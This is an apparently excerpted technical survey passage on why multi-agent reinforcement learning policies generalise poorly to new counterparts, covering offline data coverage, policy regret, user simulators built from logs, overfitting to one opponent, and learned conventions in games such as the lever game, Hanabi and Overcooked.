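The new condition can require far fewer observations. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three actions per player, in which each deviation from equilibrium lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least 0.25. The equilibrium makes up a share p₁ of the log, and each of the four deviations a much smaller share p₂. For an accuracy of ε, the analysis based on unilateral coverage requires about 1/(p₂ε²) observations, while theirs requires the larger of 1/p₂ and 1/(p₁ε²). With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 observations instead of ten million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But a deviation can be ruled out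 only if the log contains some examples of it, so the new condition doesn't help with Cui and Du's two games.

### Counterparts that react to the learner

These coverage conditions assume that the same actions in the same situation always have the same consequences. But a counterpart may respond to the learner's general policy, in which case a log can be misleading even if it contains every action many times. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a peasant who can plant corn seed or eat it, and a ruler who taxes the harvest of four units. The ruler takes one unit in peacetime and all four in wartime, and war is as likely as peace. The peasant plants because planting leaves an average of 1.5 units after tax, while eating the seed gives only one. An economist who studies the records finds that the high tax raises four units and the low tax one, and recommends the high tax every year. The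 peasant stops planting after learning of the new policy, and revenue falls to zero.

The ruler can at least go back to the old policy, but with some counterparts a single experiment does permanent damage. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game repeats, a player can use the *grim-trigger* strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. After a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner playing grim trigger has the same history as one who would cooperate whatever happened. The learner can find out which it is facing only by defecting, and that permanently ends the cooperation if the partner is playing grim trigger.

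*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 0.6 per round from mutual cooperation and 0.2 from mutual defection. In 100 rounds against grim trigger, a learner that always cooperates earns 60. A learner that always defects earns 0.2 in each of the last 99 rounds, so its total is 20.8 even if it earns 1 in the first round.

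*External regret*, the standard measure of performance in online learning, misses this loss. It compares the learner's total with what the best single action would have earned against the moves the counterpart actually made. Grim trigger defected from the second round on, and the best reply to defection is to defect, so always defecting has zero external regret.

As Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out, this comparison imagines that the counterpart reacts to one series of actions while the learner secretly plays another. They proposed *policy regret*, in which the counterpart also reacts to the alternative actions:

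policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Here X_t is the learner's action in round t, f_t is the loss in that round given all the actions up to then, y is a single action repeated in every round, and the sums run over all T rounds. The learner that always defected has a policy regret of at least 60 − 20.8 = 39.2, measured in earnings.

Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every reactive counterpart. If an algorithm has some probability p of opening with a particular action, a counterpart can impose a loss of 1 in every later round after that opening, and no loss otherwise. The algorithm's expected loss over T rounds is then about pT, although repeating any other action would have incurred no loss. This counterpart is as unforgiving as grim trigger, but the action it punishes is arbitrary, so the algorithm had no basis for avoiding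 it.

Success is possible if the counterpart's behaviour depends only on the learner's last m actions. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds, so that by the end of the block the counterpart is reacting only to that action, and update its strategy once per block. Arora and colleagues showed that, with a fixed number of actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average regret per round tends to zero. A tit-for-tat player, for example, only copies the other player's previous move, so a learner that has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating again.

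Later work has widened the range of games covered more than the range of counterparts. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) reduces the growth of policy regret to roughly √T in games with hidden information, but assumes that the counterpart's memory is limited or fades and that its responses change smoothly with the learner's policy. A counterpart who never forgives a defection in an earlier encounter violates the memory assumption.

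### Simulators built from logs

Developers often train dialogue agents on fixed logs, turn by turn. The model reads a recorded conversation up to some point, writes the next message and receives a reward, but the next training example comes from the log again, whatever the model wrote. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, analysed how the conversations in use then drift away from those in training. If the new policy's choices differ from the logged ones by an amount ε_i at turn i, the difference in return over H turns is at most

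R_max · Σ (H − i) ε_i

where i runs from 0 to H − 1 and R_max is the largest possible reward per turn. The factor H − i appears because an early difference can alter every later turn. If the differences are all equal, the bound is proportional to H(H + 1)/2, which is 55 for ten turns and 210 for twenty. Real losses can be much smaller, but the mechanism is easy to see in a tutoring session. A tutor trained on flawless recorded lessons makes a small error, the student objects, and the log contains no example of how to recover.

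Practice with a simulated user exposes the model to the consequences of its own messages. But the simulator's errors at each turn appear in a bound of the same form, so they can also accumulate. In maths tutoring, accuracy was 85.0% after training on fixed histories, 89.3% with a simulator that was only prompted to play the user, and 91.5% with one fine-tuned on dialogues. In document editing, practice with the prompted simulator lowered the original model's score from 32.2 to 26.1. The fine-tuned simulator gave 34.6, hardly different from the 33.8 for fixed histories. A larger language model played the user in the fine-tuning dialogues, so these experiments do not establish how closely either simulator resembled people.

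A simulator can also learn too much from a log. Developers often label each recorded conversation by how it went, then train the simulator to produce the user's messages given the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) showed that this creates *look-ahead bias*, because the label depends partly on what the recorded agent did later. In the bargaining game, a simulator trained to play "a counterpart who reaches a deal" might accept a demand of 9, because every recorded encounter with that label ended in acceptance.

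In their example, a shop sells two items. When an agent recommends them, customers buy one 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the recorded agent recommended them equally often, half of the recorded conversations are labeled "purchase". A developer then tests a better agent that always recommends the popular item, but gives the simulator labels in the recorded proportions. The simulated purchase rate is still 50%, although real customers would buy 80% of the time.

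The distortion can grow with the length of the conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on conversations between people and shopping assistants and tested them with four assistants whose conversations they had held out. With the standard method, the variance in the number of words per simulated user was 1.76 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in those with six or more turns. They reduced the second figure to 1.07 by having the simulator infer the user's state afresh at each turn from the conversation so far, and by giving it a description of the assistant's policy. These changes remove information the simulator should not have had and help it generalise across assistants, but the conversations still contain no record of how any user would have replied to a message that nobody sent.

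### Pessimism and its limit

The usual answer to missing data is *pessimism*, which means valuing each action at its lower confidence bound, the lowest return still plausible given the data. A well-tested action keeps most of its estimated value, while an untested one gets the lowest value possible. This stops a policy from choosing an action merely because nobody has recorded it failing. In single-agent learning, pessimism also makes it enough for the data to cover one good policy. In games, Cui and Du's algorithm lowers the row player's estimated payoffs and raises the column player's, by amounts that shrink as observations accumulate. It then solves the game separately for each player with these adjusted payoffs, and under unilateral coverage the result approaches an equilibrium.

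Without that coverage, a pessimistic algorithm can protect a player but cannot find the equilibrium. In Cui and Du's pair of games, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the algorithm sets the missing payoff to 0 for the row player, who then chooses a1. This secures 0.25 in either game, the most that the row player can guarantee from the log. The algorithm sets the same payoff to 1 for the column player, who then chooses b2. In both games, this pair of choices is 0.5 away from equilibrium, twice as far as if both players chose each action half the time.

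Another family of methods penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy instead of using lower bounds. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) gives guarantees for this approach, but they still require unilateral coverage.

Pessimism can also preserve the false beliefs described earlier. The firm that has only ever demanded 6 has no evidence about 7, so a pessimistic policy values 7 at zero and demands 6 again. That is sensible if the log is all the data the firm will ever have. But if the firm keeps negotiating and updates the policy from new encounters, it will still never demand 7.

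These lower bounds also don't allow for a change of counterpart. Suppose the log comes from the counterpart that always chose b2. A policy that treats this counterpart as part of the environment plays a2, which has a lower bound close to 0.75. A policy that allows for b1 has no data on either action against b1, so both have a lower bound of zero and pessimism gives no reason to prefer either. Finding a safe response then requires assumptions about the game or about what other counterparts might do.

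## How training turns one counterpart's habits into a strategy

A learner that can practise against a frozen counterpart for as long as it likes can try every action and see the reply, so missing replies aren't a problem. The resulting policy may still do badly with other counterparts, and longer training can make it worse. Ordinary overfitting happens when a model has too little data and fits accidents of its sample, and a larger sample fixes it. Here the learner may have learned its counterpart's behaviour perfectly, but that behaviour includes real habits that other counterparts lack.

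A best response uses every regularity in the counterpart's behaviour that increases the learner's return, whether or not other counterparts share it. In the bargaining game, a learner that raises its demand from 3 to 5 gains two units with any counterpart. Raising it from 5 to 7 gains another two units in training, but two in five counterparts would not accept a demand of 7. The training return rises by the same amount in both cases, so it doesn't show which gain depends on the particular counterpart.

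### Why longer training can hurt

Suppose a learner starts by choosing each demand from 1 to 9 equally often. As it trains against the counterpart with a threshold of 8, it chooses each demand with a probability proportional to exp(β × the demand's return in training), where β starts at zero and grows. This is an idealised model of how reinforcement learning shifts probability towards actions that have earned higher returns.

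| β | Average return in training | Average return in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 8.0 | 3.2 |

At first the learner mostly stops making very low demands, which earn little with anyone, so its returns in training and in use both rise. Later it mostly moves from demands of 5, 6 and 7 to a demand of 8, which raises the return in training and lowers the return in use. By the end, the training return has doubled and the return in use is back where it was when the learner chose at random. Stopping when the return in use peaks would help, but the training scores contain no sign of that peak. Even at the peak, the policy earns only 3.8 in use, compared with 5 for always demanding 5.

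### The gap as a covariance

In an appendix to the IB-RL paper, Wang and colleagues derive the covariance formula for the generalisation gap. Write p(τ) for the probability of an encounter τ when the policy meets its training counterpart, and q(τ) for its probability when the counterpart comes from the population. The ratio

w(τ) = q(τ) / p(τ)

is how many times likelier the encounter is with new counterparts than with the training one. The policy's own action probabilities are the same in p and q, so they cancel, and w depends only on how the counterparts reply. For a single new counterpart, w is a product with one ratio for each reply, so small differences add up. If the new counterpart is 20% less likely to give each of ten replies, w is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. For a population, w is the average of these products.

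The derivation takes three steps, with E and Cov calculated over encounters with the training counterpart:

1. The return in use is J_deploy = Σ q(τ)R(τ) = Σ p(τ)w(τ)R(τ) = E[wR].
2. By the definition of covariance, E[wR] = E[w]·E[R] + Cov(R, w).
3. E[R] is J_train, and E[w] = Σ p(τ)·q(τ)/p(τ) = Σ q(τ) = 1.

Therefore J_deploy = J_train + Cov(R, w), and

gap = J_train − J_deploy = −Cov(R, w) = Cov(R, 1 − w)

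Because 1 − w averages zero, the gap also equals E[R(1 − w)]. An encounter that is equally likely with everyone has w = 1 and adds nothing to this average. A policy can therefore earn any amount from shared habits without creating a gap.

To apply the formula to the bargaining game, suppose the training counterpart accepts a demand of 8 with probability 0.9 instead of always, and the population accepts it with probability 0.4.

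| Reply to a demand of 8 | Probability in training | Probability in use | w | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 8 |
| Refuse | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 0 |

The average return is 7.2 in training and 3.2 in use, a gap of 4.0. The average of w is 0.9 × 0.444 + 0.1 × 6 = 1, and the average of wR is 0.9 × 0.444 × 8 = 3.2, so Cov(R, w) is 3.2 − 7.2 = −4.0, which matches the gap in size.

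The last step of the derivation requires the training counterpart to have some chance of giving each reply that others might give. Otherwise some of the encounters in q never occur in training, and the average of w falls below 1. The appendix reverses this condition. It requires every new counterpart to have some chance of giving each of the training counterpart's replies, which keeps w above zero but doesn't make it average 1.

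A variant of the game shows the difference. The training counterpart always accepts 8. In the population, one counterpart in five does the same, and the other four each accept it a quarter of the time. Accepting is the training counterpart's only reply, and every new counterpart gives that reply at least a quarter of the time, so the appendix's condition holds. The population still accepts 8 in 40% of encounters, so the gap is 4.8 but the covariance is zero, as in the original game.

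An extra term repairs the formula. Let m be the share of encounters in use that could also have occurred in training, and let R_new be the average return in the rest. Then

gap = Cov(R, 1 − w) + (1 − m)(J_train − R_new)

In the variant, m is 0.4 and R_new is zero, so the extra term is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. Someone who has access to only the training counterpart cannot measure either m or R_new.

Very rare replies cause nearly as much trouble as missing ones. If the training counterpart refused 8 once in a thousand encounters, the original formula would hold exactly, with w = 600 after a refusal. But about 90% of 100-encounter samples would contain no refusal, and the covariance in those samples would be zero. Calculating w also requires knowing how often new counterparts give each reply. So the formula can explain a gap but not predict it from training data, and Wang and colleagues present it as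 a characterisation, not a guarantee.

### Contests with a change of opponent

Poker gives unusually direct evidence because researchers can closely approximate a best response by computation instead of relying on a learner to find one. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling did this for seven programs that play two-player Texas Hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). For each program, they recorded hands of its play, typically five million, used them to model the program in a simplified version of the game, and computed the best response to the model. Each response beat the program it targeted, by between 0.03 and 2.17 small bets per hand (a small bet is the fixed stake in the early rounds). The responses lost 35 of their 42 pairings with programs they did not target.

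Many of these losses were to weak players. The program A60 lost 2.17 small bets per hand to the response that targeted it, more than the 0.75 a player loses by folding every hand, but the other six responses all lost to A60. A strategy close to equilibrium, which did not target any particular program, beat all seven programs but won only 0.09 small bets per hand from A60.

Four of the seven cross-program wins came within one family of three similar programs, so a response can carry over to programs that share habits. But its winnings fell even between two programs in that family, S1239 and S1399, which differed only in how long their designers had run the same calculation. The response to S1399 won 0.075 small bets per hand from S1239, about 30% less than the 0.106 that S1239's own response won.

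In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a policy against frozen versions of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The policy won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into letting a large ring of its stones be captured. Other superhuman Go programs shared this habit, so the trick worked against them without further training, and human experts learned to use it against them too. Human amateurs, however, could beat the policy. Its generalisation gap would therefore be modest if it were tested against a range of Go programs, but very large if it were tested against people.

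In the bargaining and poker examples, different counterparts call for different strategies, but policies can also overfit when one simple rule wins against every opponent. This happens in a game that Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used to test learning algorithms in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*. An attacker has pieces on levels 0 to K and wins if any piece reaches level K. On each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level.

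A piece on level i is worth 2^−(K − i), its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random. If the total value starts below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the more valuable set each turn. The surviving set then has at most half the total, and moving up doubles its value, so the total stays below 1. A piece at the top is worth 1, so none can get there.

Raghu and colleagues trained defenders by reinforcement learning with a starting value of 0.95 and between 5 and 25 levels. The training attacker played optimally, dividing the value as evenly as possible. The defenders did well against it but much worse against an attacker that divided the pieces unevenly, with 10% to 40% of the value in the smaller set, even though the uneven attacker is easier to beat in theory.

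Arithmetic suggests a reason. If the attacker splits a value of 0.95 exactly in half, the surviving set is worth 0.475 and doubles back to 0.95 whichever set the defender destroys, so a defender can win without learning to compare the sets. If the split is 10% to 90%, destroying the less valuable set leaves 0.855, which doubles to 1.71, and a good attacker can then force a win. Raghu and colleagues also found that trained defenders sometimes destroyed an empty set instead of a set with one piece.

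In the bargaining game, the best response is a single demand that suits few other counterparts. In the attacker-defender game, many policies beat the optimal attacker, including one that beats every attacker, but that policy earns no higher return in training than the others. Training against a more varied opponent can help. In a comparison over eight random seeds (separate runs with different random starting points), defenders that trained alongside a learning attacker did noticeably better against the uneven attacker, which they had never faced.

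But a learning opponent does not guarantee enough variety. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete in physical games such as sumo wrestling. They observed that after very long training, policies did well against particular types of opponent but failed against others, such as opponents trained from a different random seed. Those opponents had the same body, rules and learning algorithm. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, which covers the same work, describes the policies as "precisely tailored to counter specific opponents".

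Bansal and colleagues then tested a remedy. They trained three sumo policies as a pool, each facing opponents picked at random from the pool. They trained three more separately, each against itself. At each stage of training, the best policy from the pool played 800 games against the best of the other three. The pool's policy did significantly better with the humanoid body. With the ant body, the two did about equally well, perhaps because ants from different runs behaved too much alike for the pool to add variety.

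Policies also did better when their training opponents included older versions of themselves. In another sumo experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained one humanoid policy only against the latest version of itself and another against versions from the second half of its history so far. In matches among four policies with different training schedules, the first won 25% of its games on average and the second won 63%. Ant policies did best when their opponents were drawn from the whole history, with a win rate of 50%, compared with 34% when they trained only against the latest version.

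Training against one opponent does not always leave a policy worse with others than it was at the start. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied Core War, a game in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. For each of 294 programs written by people, they had a language model evolve an opponent over 1,000 steps. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the 294. Each one beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, a sign of heavy specialisation.

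But a program that the language model wrote without any evolution beat only 1.7%. That figure leaves out ties, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to suggest that practice against one opponent taught skills that also worked against others. In the bargaining table's terms, both returns had risen since the start. Only tests at intermediate stages could show whether the return with other opponents had already passed its peak.

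### When the counterpart matters less

If a policy's return hardly depends on whom it meets, the gap will be small however long it trains. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of this dependence, the *Level of Influence*, in *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a self-driving car, which interacts little with other drivers on a motorway but constantly at a crowded roundabout.

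For a policy φ, a counterpart θ and a return R, the measure is

Level of Influence = Σ_φ P(φ) Σ_θ P(θ) · KL( P(R | θ, φ) ‖ P(R | φ) )

P(R | θ, φ) is the distribution of returns with a particular counterpart, and P(R | φ) is the distribution across all counterparts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the first differs from the second and is zero if they are the same. The Level of Influence is therefore how much information the counterpart's identity gives about the policy's return, averaged over policies. If it is zero, the between-counterpart variance σ_u² is also zero, and using one counterpart is as good as using many.

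In the original bargaining game, where thresholds are fixed, the Level of Influence is zero for a demand of 5, because everyone accepts it. Demands of 7 and 8 both score 0.97 bits, but the gap is 2.8 for a demand of 7 and 4.8 for a demand of 8. Demands of 6 and 9 both score 0.72 bits, although the gap for a demand of 9 is negative. A score of zero therefore rules out a gap, but a higher score does not show how large the gap is or whether it is positive or negative.

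Chen and colleagues tested whether the Level of Influence predicts how much policies benefit from training with more varied partners. They used four games, each on four maps, and compared policies trained by self-play with policies trained in populations of three and five. All the policies then played with the same four versions of a separately trained policy. In one game, Chicken, each player would like the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does. On the Chicken map with the highest Level of Influence, 1.44, the average reward was 64.5 after self-play and 74.3 after training in a population of five. On the map with the lowest, 1.23, the averages were 60.4 and 60.6.

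Across the four maps, the correlation between the Level of Influence and the average improvement was 0.99 in Chicken, 0.94 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.87 and 0.86 in two coordination games. With only four maps, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and only the one for Chicken does. The agreement among the four games makes coincidence less likely. However, Chen and colleagues caution that Level of Influence values from different games are not comparable, so there is no general threshold below which one counterpart is enough.

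Estimating the measure also requires more than one counterpart. Chen and colleagues used versions saved at different stages of five self-play runs as stand-ins for the unknown population. If these stand-ins share a habit that real counterparts lack, the estimate will be too low.

Low influence might help to explain a favourable result in rummy, where much of a player's success depends on arranging its own cards. *IRumAI* (2026) reports that a policy that practised only against two simple, fixed programs transferred to stronger, search-based ones. But the policy had first learned to imitate one of the stronger programs from 10,000 of that program's self-play games, and a penalty kept it close to this starting point early in reinforcement learning. Some of its success against the stronger programs may therefore come from the imitation, not from practice with the simple ones.

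## How cooperating partners develop conventions that outsiders do not share

Two policies that learn together start with no habits and develop them jointly, whereas a frozen counterpart already has habits when the learner starts training. Learning together often produces a *convention*, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if both sides share it, such as driving on the left.

If both sides of the bargaining game learn, any split can become a convention. Suppose the policy has learned to demand 7 units and the counterpart has learned to accept any demand up to 7. The policy would get less by changing its demand, and the counterpart would get nothing instead of 3 units if it refused. A pair that has settled on 5 is just as stable, and the rules of the game don't favour either split. But the first pair's policy would get nothing from the second pair's counterpart, which would refuse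 a demand for 7.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a single choice. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn its payoff. Otherwise, they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9.

Suppose two learners begin by choosing levers at random, and a few lucky matches on lever 3 raise its probability to 0.2 for both of them. The remaining 0.8 is split equally among the other nine levers. Choosing lever 3 now earns 0.2 on average, while choosing any other lever with a reward of 1.0 earns 0.089. Reinforcement learning therefore makes each learner choose lever 3 more often, which raises the other learner's return from choosing it, until both choose it every time and earn 1.0.

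Which lever a pair settles on depends on luck. When players from two separately trained pairs meet, they choose the same lever about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Each one plays perfectly with its own partner, so the generalisation gap is 0.89.

Strangers can do much better by choosing the lever that pays 0.9. It is the only one that stands out, so two players who reason this way will both choose it and earn 0.9. Training that maximises a pair's score will never select it, because a pair that has practised together can earn 1.0 with another lever. The 0.9 lever beats a random pick from the other nine only if the partner chooses it more than 11% of the time, and it earns nothing with a partner trained by self-play. No lever succeeds with every partner, whereas a demand of 5 in the bargaining game succeeds with the whole population.

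Partners can also settle on an arbitrary division of labour. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents together to cover three landmarks, one each. In one typical run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes. The researchers then replaced its two teammates with programs that always went to fixed landmarks. When the programs left landmark 3 free, the team succeeded in 78% of episodes, compared with 48% for the three trained agents. The team succeeded in only 5% of episodes when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was free.

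Each agent always received its teammates' positions in the same order, so it could learn where a particular teammate usually went. When Matiisen and colleagues shuffled this order before every training episode, the agents did about as well with the fixed programs as with each other.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, applies the same idea to any known symmetry of a game. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the situations and actions that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest average return, J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

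E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In practice, each player sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode, so the two cannot agree on a label.

In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of swapping the nine equal levers among themselves. If a policy chooses the distinctive lever with probability p, its Other-Play return is

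0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

however it divides its other choices. A policy that always chooses lever 3 has p = 0 and scores 0.11 in training, which is what it would earn with strangers. The maximum is 0.9, at p = 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the lever game, agents trained this way earned 0.9 both in training and with separately trained agents of the same kind.

The designer has to give the algorithm the symmetries in advance. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. They instead train several levels of policies at the same time, with each level learning to respond to the one below. The resulting agents coordinated well in the card game Hanabi with partners they had not trained with. But the method fails in the lever game. If the lowest level plays at random, each of the nine equal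 levers earns 0.1 on average against it, and the distinctive one earns 0.09. The next level therefore picks one of the nine arbitrarily, and the levels above copy that choice.

Other-Play also assumes that the partner's designer uses the same method. *A New Formalism, Method And Open Issues For Zero-shot Coordination* showed that even then, separate training runs can choose different policies that score equally well but don't work together. Other-Play is therefore not the best rule that both designers could adopt, contrary to what Hu and colleagues had argued. For example, suppose an eleventh lever paid 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. It would stand out as much as the 0.9 lever and have the same average payoff, so one run might choose the new lever and another the 0.9 lever. The paper adds a tie-breaking step for such cases.

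### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of how much policies depend on their training partners, called *joint-policy correlation*. They repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They then paired every player 1 with every player 2 and recorded the two players' total return, averaged over 100 episodes. If D̄ is the average for players from the same run and Ō the average for players from different runs, the proportional loss is

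R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

This is the generalisation gap as a share of the training return, with the other runs standing in for the population.

Suppose five pairs learn the bargaining game, and each settles on a different whole number from 5 to 9 as both its demand and its threshold. Each pair always reaches a deal, so D̄ is 10 units. Matching each policy with the counterparts from the other pairs gives 20 combinations. In half of these, the demand exceeds the threshold and the deal fails, so Ō is 5 and R₋ is 0.5.

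Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in three simple games. In laser tag, a player earns a point by tagging the other with a beam of light. In gathering, the players collect apples. In pathfind, both players earn a point when both reach their destinations.

| Game and map | Same run (D̄) | Different runs (Ō) | Loss (R₋) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
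| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The published averages for the small3 map give 60.7%, slightly less than the published loss.) In laser tag, the loss grew with the size of the map, as the players could see less of it. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the gathering and pathfind games show almost no loss because they don't require coordination. The players in laser tag, like those in sumo wrestling, had no shared goal when the losses arose.

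### Hanabi

Conventions matter more in Hanabi because the players must communicate through their moves. They try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. The game ends if they play three wrong cards. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. Players share a limited supply of hints about the colour or rank of each other's cards, and pairs can agree on further meanings for these hints.

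Hu and colleagues started from SAD, which was then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. They added Other-Play, which relies on the fact that swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. They also tried an extra training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. For each method, they trained twelve agents with four network designs.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
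|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD and both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they don't show the differences in the last column. In one failed pairing of SAD agents, the first agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while the second understood it as "play your second card".

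Some Hanabi agents trained by self-play lose fewer points with new partners. In an earlier set of self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds, one scored 23.99 with its training partner and 20.99 with the others. The twelve SAD agents also differed in network design, which may explain some of their much larger loss.

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours leaves this rule unchanged, so the training did not discourage it.

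Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with the earlier self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in three. However, it had also trained on the card-prediction task, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference.

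### Overcooked

An earlier experiment with people used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained some agents by self-play and others with a model that imitated people. The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves but far worse when paired with a separate model of human play. In a study with 60 people, the agents trained with the imitation model earned significantly more points than those trained by self-play, although the difference was smaller than in simulation.

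In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually followed a convention that everyone walked in the same direction for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the loss was smaller with real people because people learned how the agents worked and adapted to them.

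Self-play agents might fail because a new partner leads them into situations they have never seen, rather than because the partner doesn't share their conventions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) supports this explanation for agents playing with other agents. In the ring-shaped kitchen, and in another where the cooks must pass items to each other, some pairs of separately trained agents failed almost completely. After training that covered a wider range of situations, every pair did well. In two other kitchens, including the one with two pots, separately trained agents had almost no trouble with each other even under standard training.

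These agents might still do poorly with people. If all the training runs lead to using only the top pot, the agents will work well together but fail with a person who uses both.

### Learning a new partner's conventions

An agent that doesn't know a convention might still learn it by practising with the new partner. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, measured how long this takes in Hanabi. They trained agents with several methods, then let each one continue learning with fixed partners that other methods had produced. Their measure, *adaptation regret*, adds up the points lost along the way:

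R_T(i, j) = T · C*_j − E[ Σ C_ij^t ]

T is the number of games, C*_j is the best possible score with partner j (taken to be 25), and C_ij^t is learner i's score with that partner in game t. A learner that scored 8, 16 and 24 in its first three games would have a regret of 17 + 9 + 1 = 27.

The starting scores were often very low, even for methods designed for coordination with strangers. Off-belief learning, for example, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, which discourages secret meanings. When paired with their own kind, one agent trained this way scored 24 and another trained with Other-Play scored 23, but they scored 0 when paired with each other.

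Learning to play well with such partners took millions of games. Off-belief learning eventually produced higher scores, but ordinary independent learners often improved faster at first. With the most varied set of partners, both started at about the same score. The independent learner was ahead after 20,000 games, which is already more than a person would play to let a partner adapt. The agent trained with off-belief learning was ahead after 200,000.

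These agents learned by slowly adjusting their network weights, and none had been trained to adapt quickly. Nekoei and colleagues' results therefore do not show how fast an agent could adapt using its memory of the current game.

### A team that coped with a stranger

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found no sign of the usual loss in performance when agents work with unfamiliar partners. In their environment, two observers look for moving targets and two drones catch them. Each agent learned independently using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). At test time, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode with a policy trained with a different algorithm.

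Independent learning earned an average reward of 125.06 with the original team and 129.38 with a replacement teammate. A second method, which trained agents with a rotating set of teammates, scored 153.38 and 174.52, respectively. It needed three times as much training, and its advantage over independent learning with a new teammate was not statistically significant. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that independent learning can produce general cooperation. In their view, teammates' behavior keeps changing as they learn, which prevents an agent from settling on an arbitrary convention.

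The results varied so much between episodes that this test could easily miss a loss. The standard deviations for independent learning were 141.62 with the original team and 153.70 with the replacement. Detecting a 10% drop with 80% probability would therefore take about 2,200 episodes in each condition, and detecting a 50% drop would take about 90. The lack of a significant difference between the two training methods also does not show that they are equally good. All the new teammates came from one algorithm, and at least three of the four agents in every test team were familiar.

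The moving-target explanation also conflicts with other results. The agents that lost up to 71.7% in laser tag were independent learners too, and each was a moving target for the other. In the lever game, both players keep learning until they agree on a lever, and then neither has a reason to change. So a moving target can delay a convention without necessarily preventing it.

The rules of the environment may explain this better. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones see it automatically, so the agents don't need to invent a signal. As in gathering, a policy may then work with a new teammate because its success depends little on that teammate's habits. LeRoy and Kolb did not test this.

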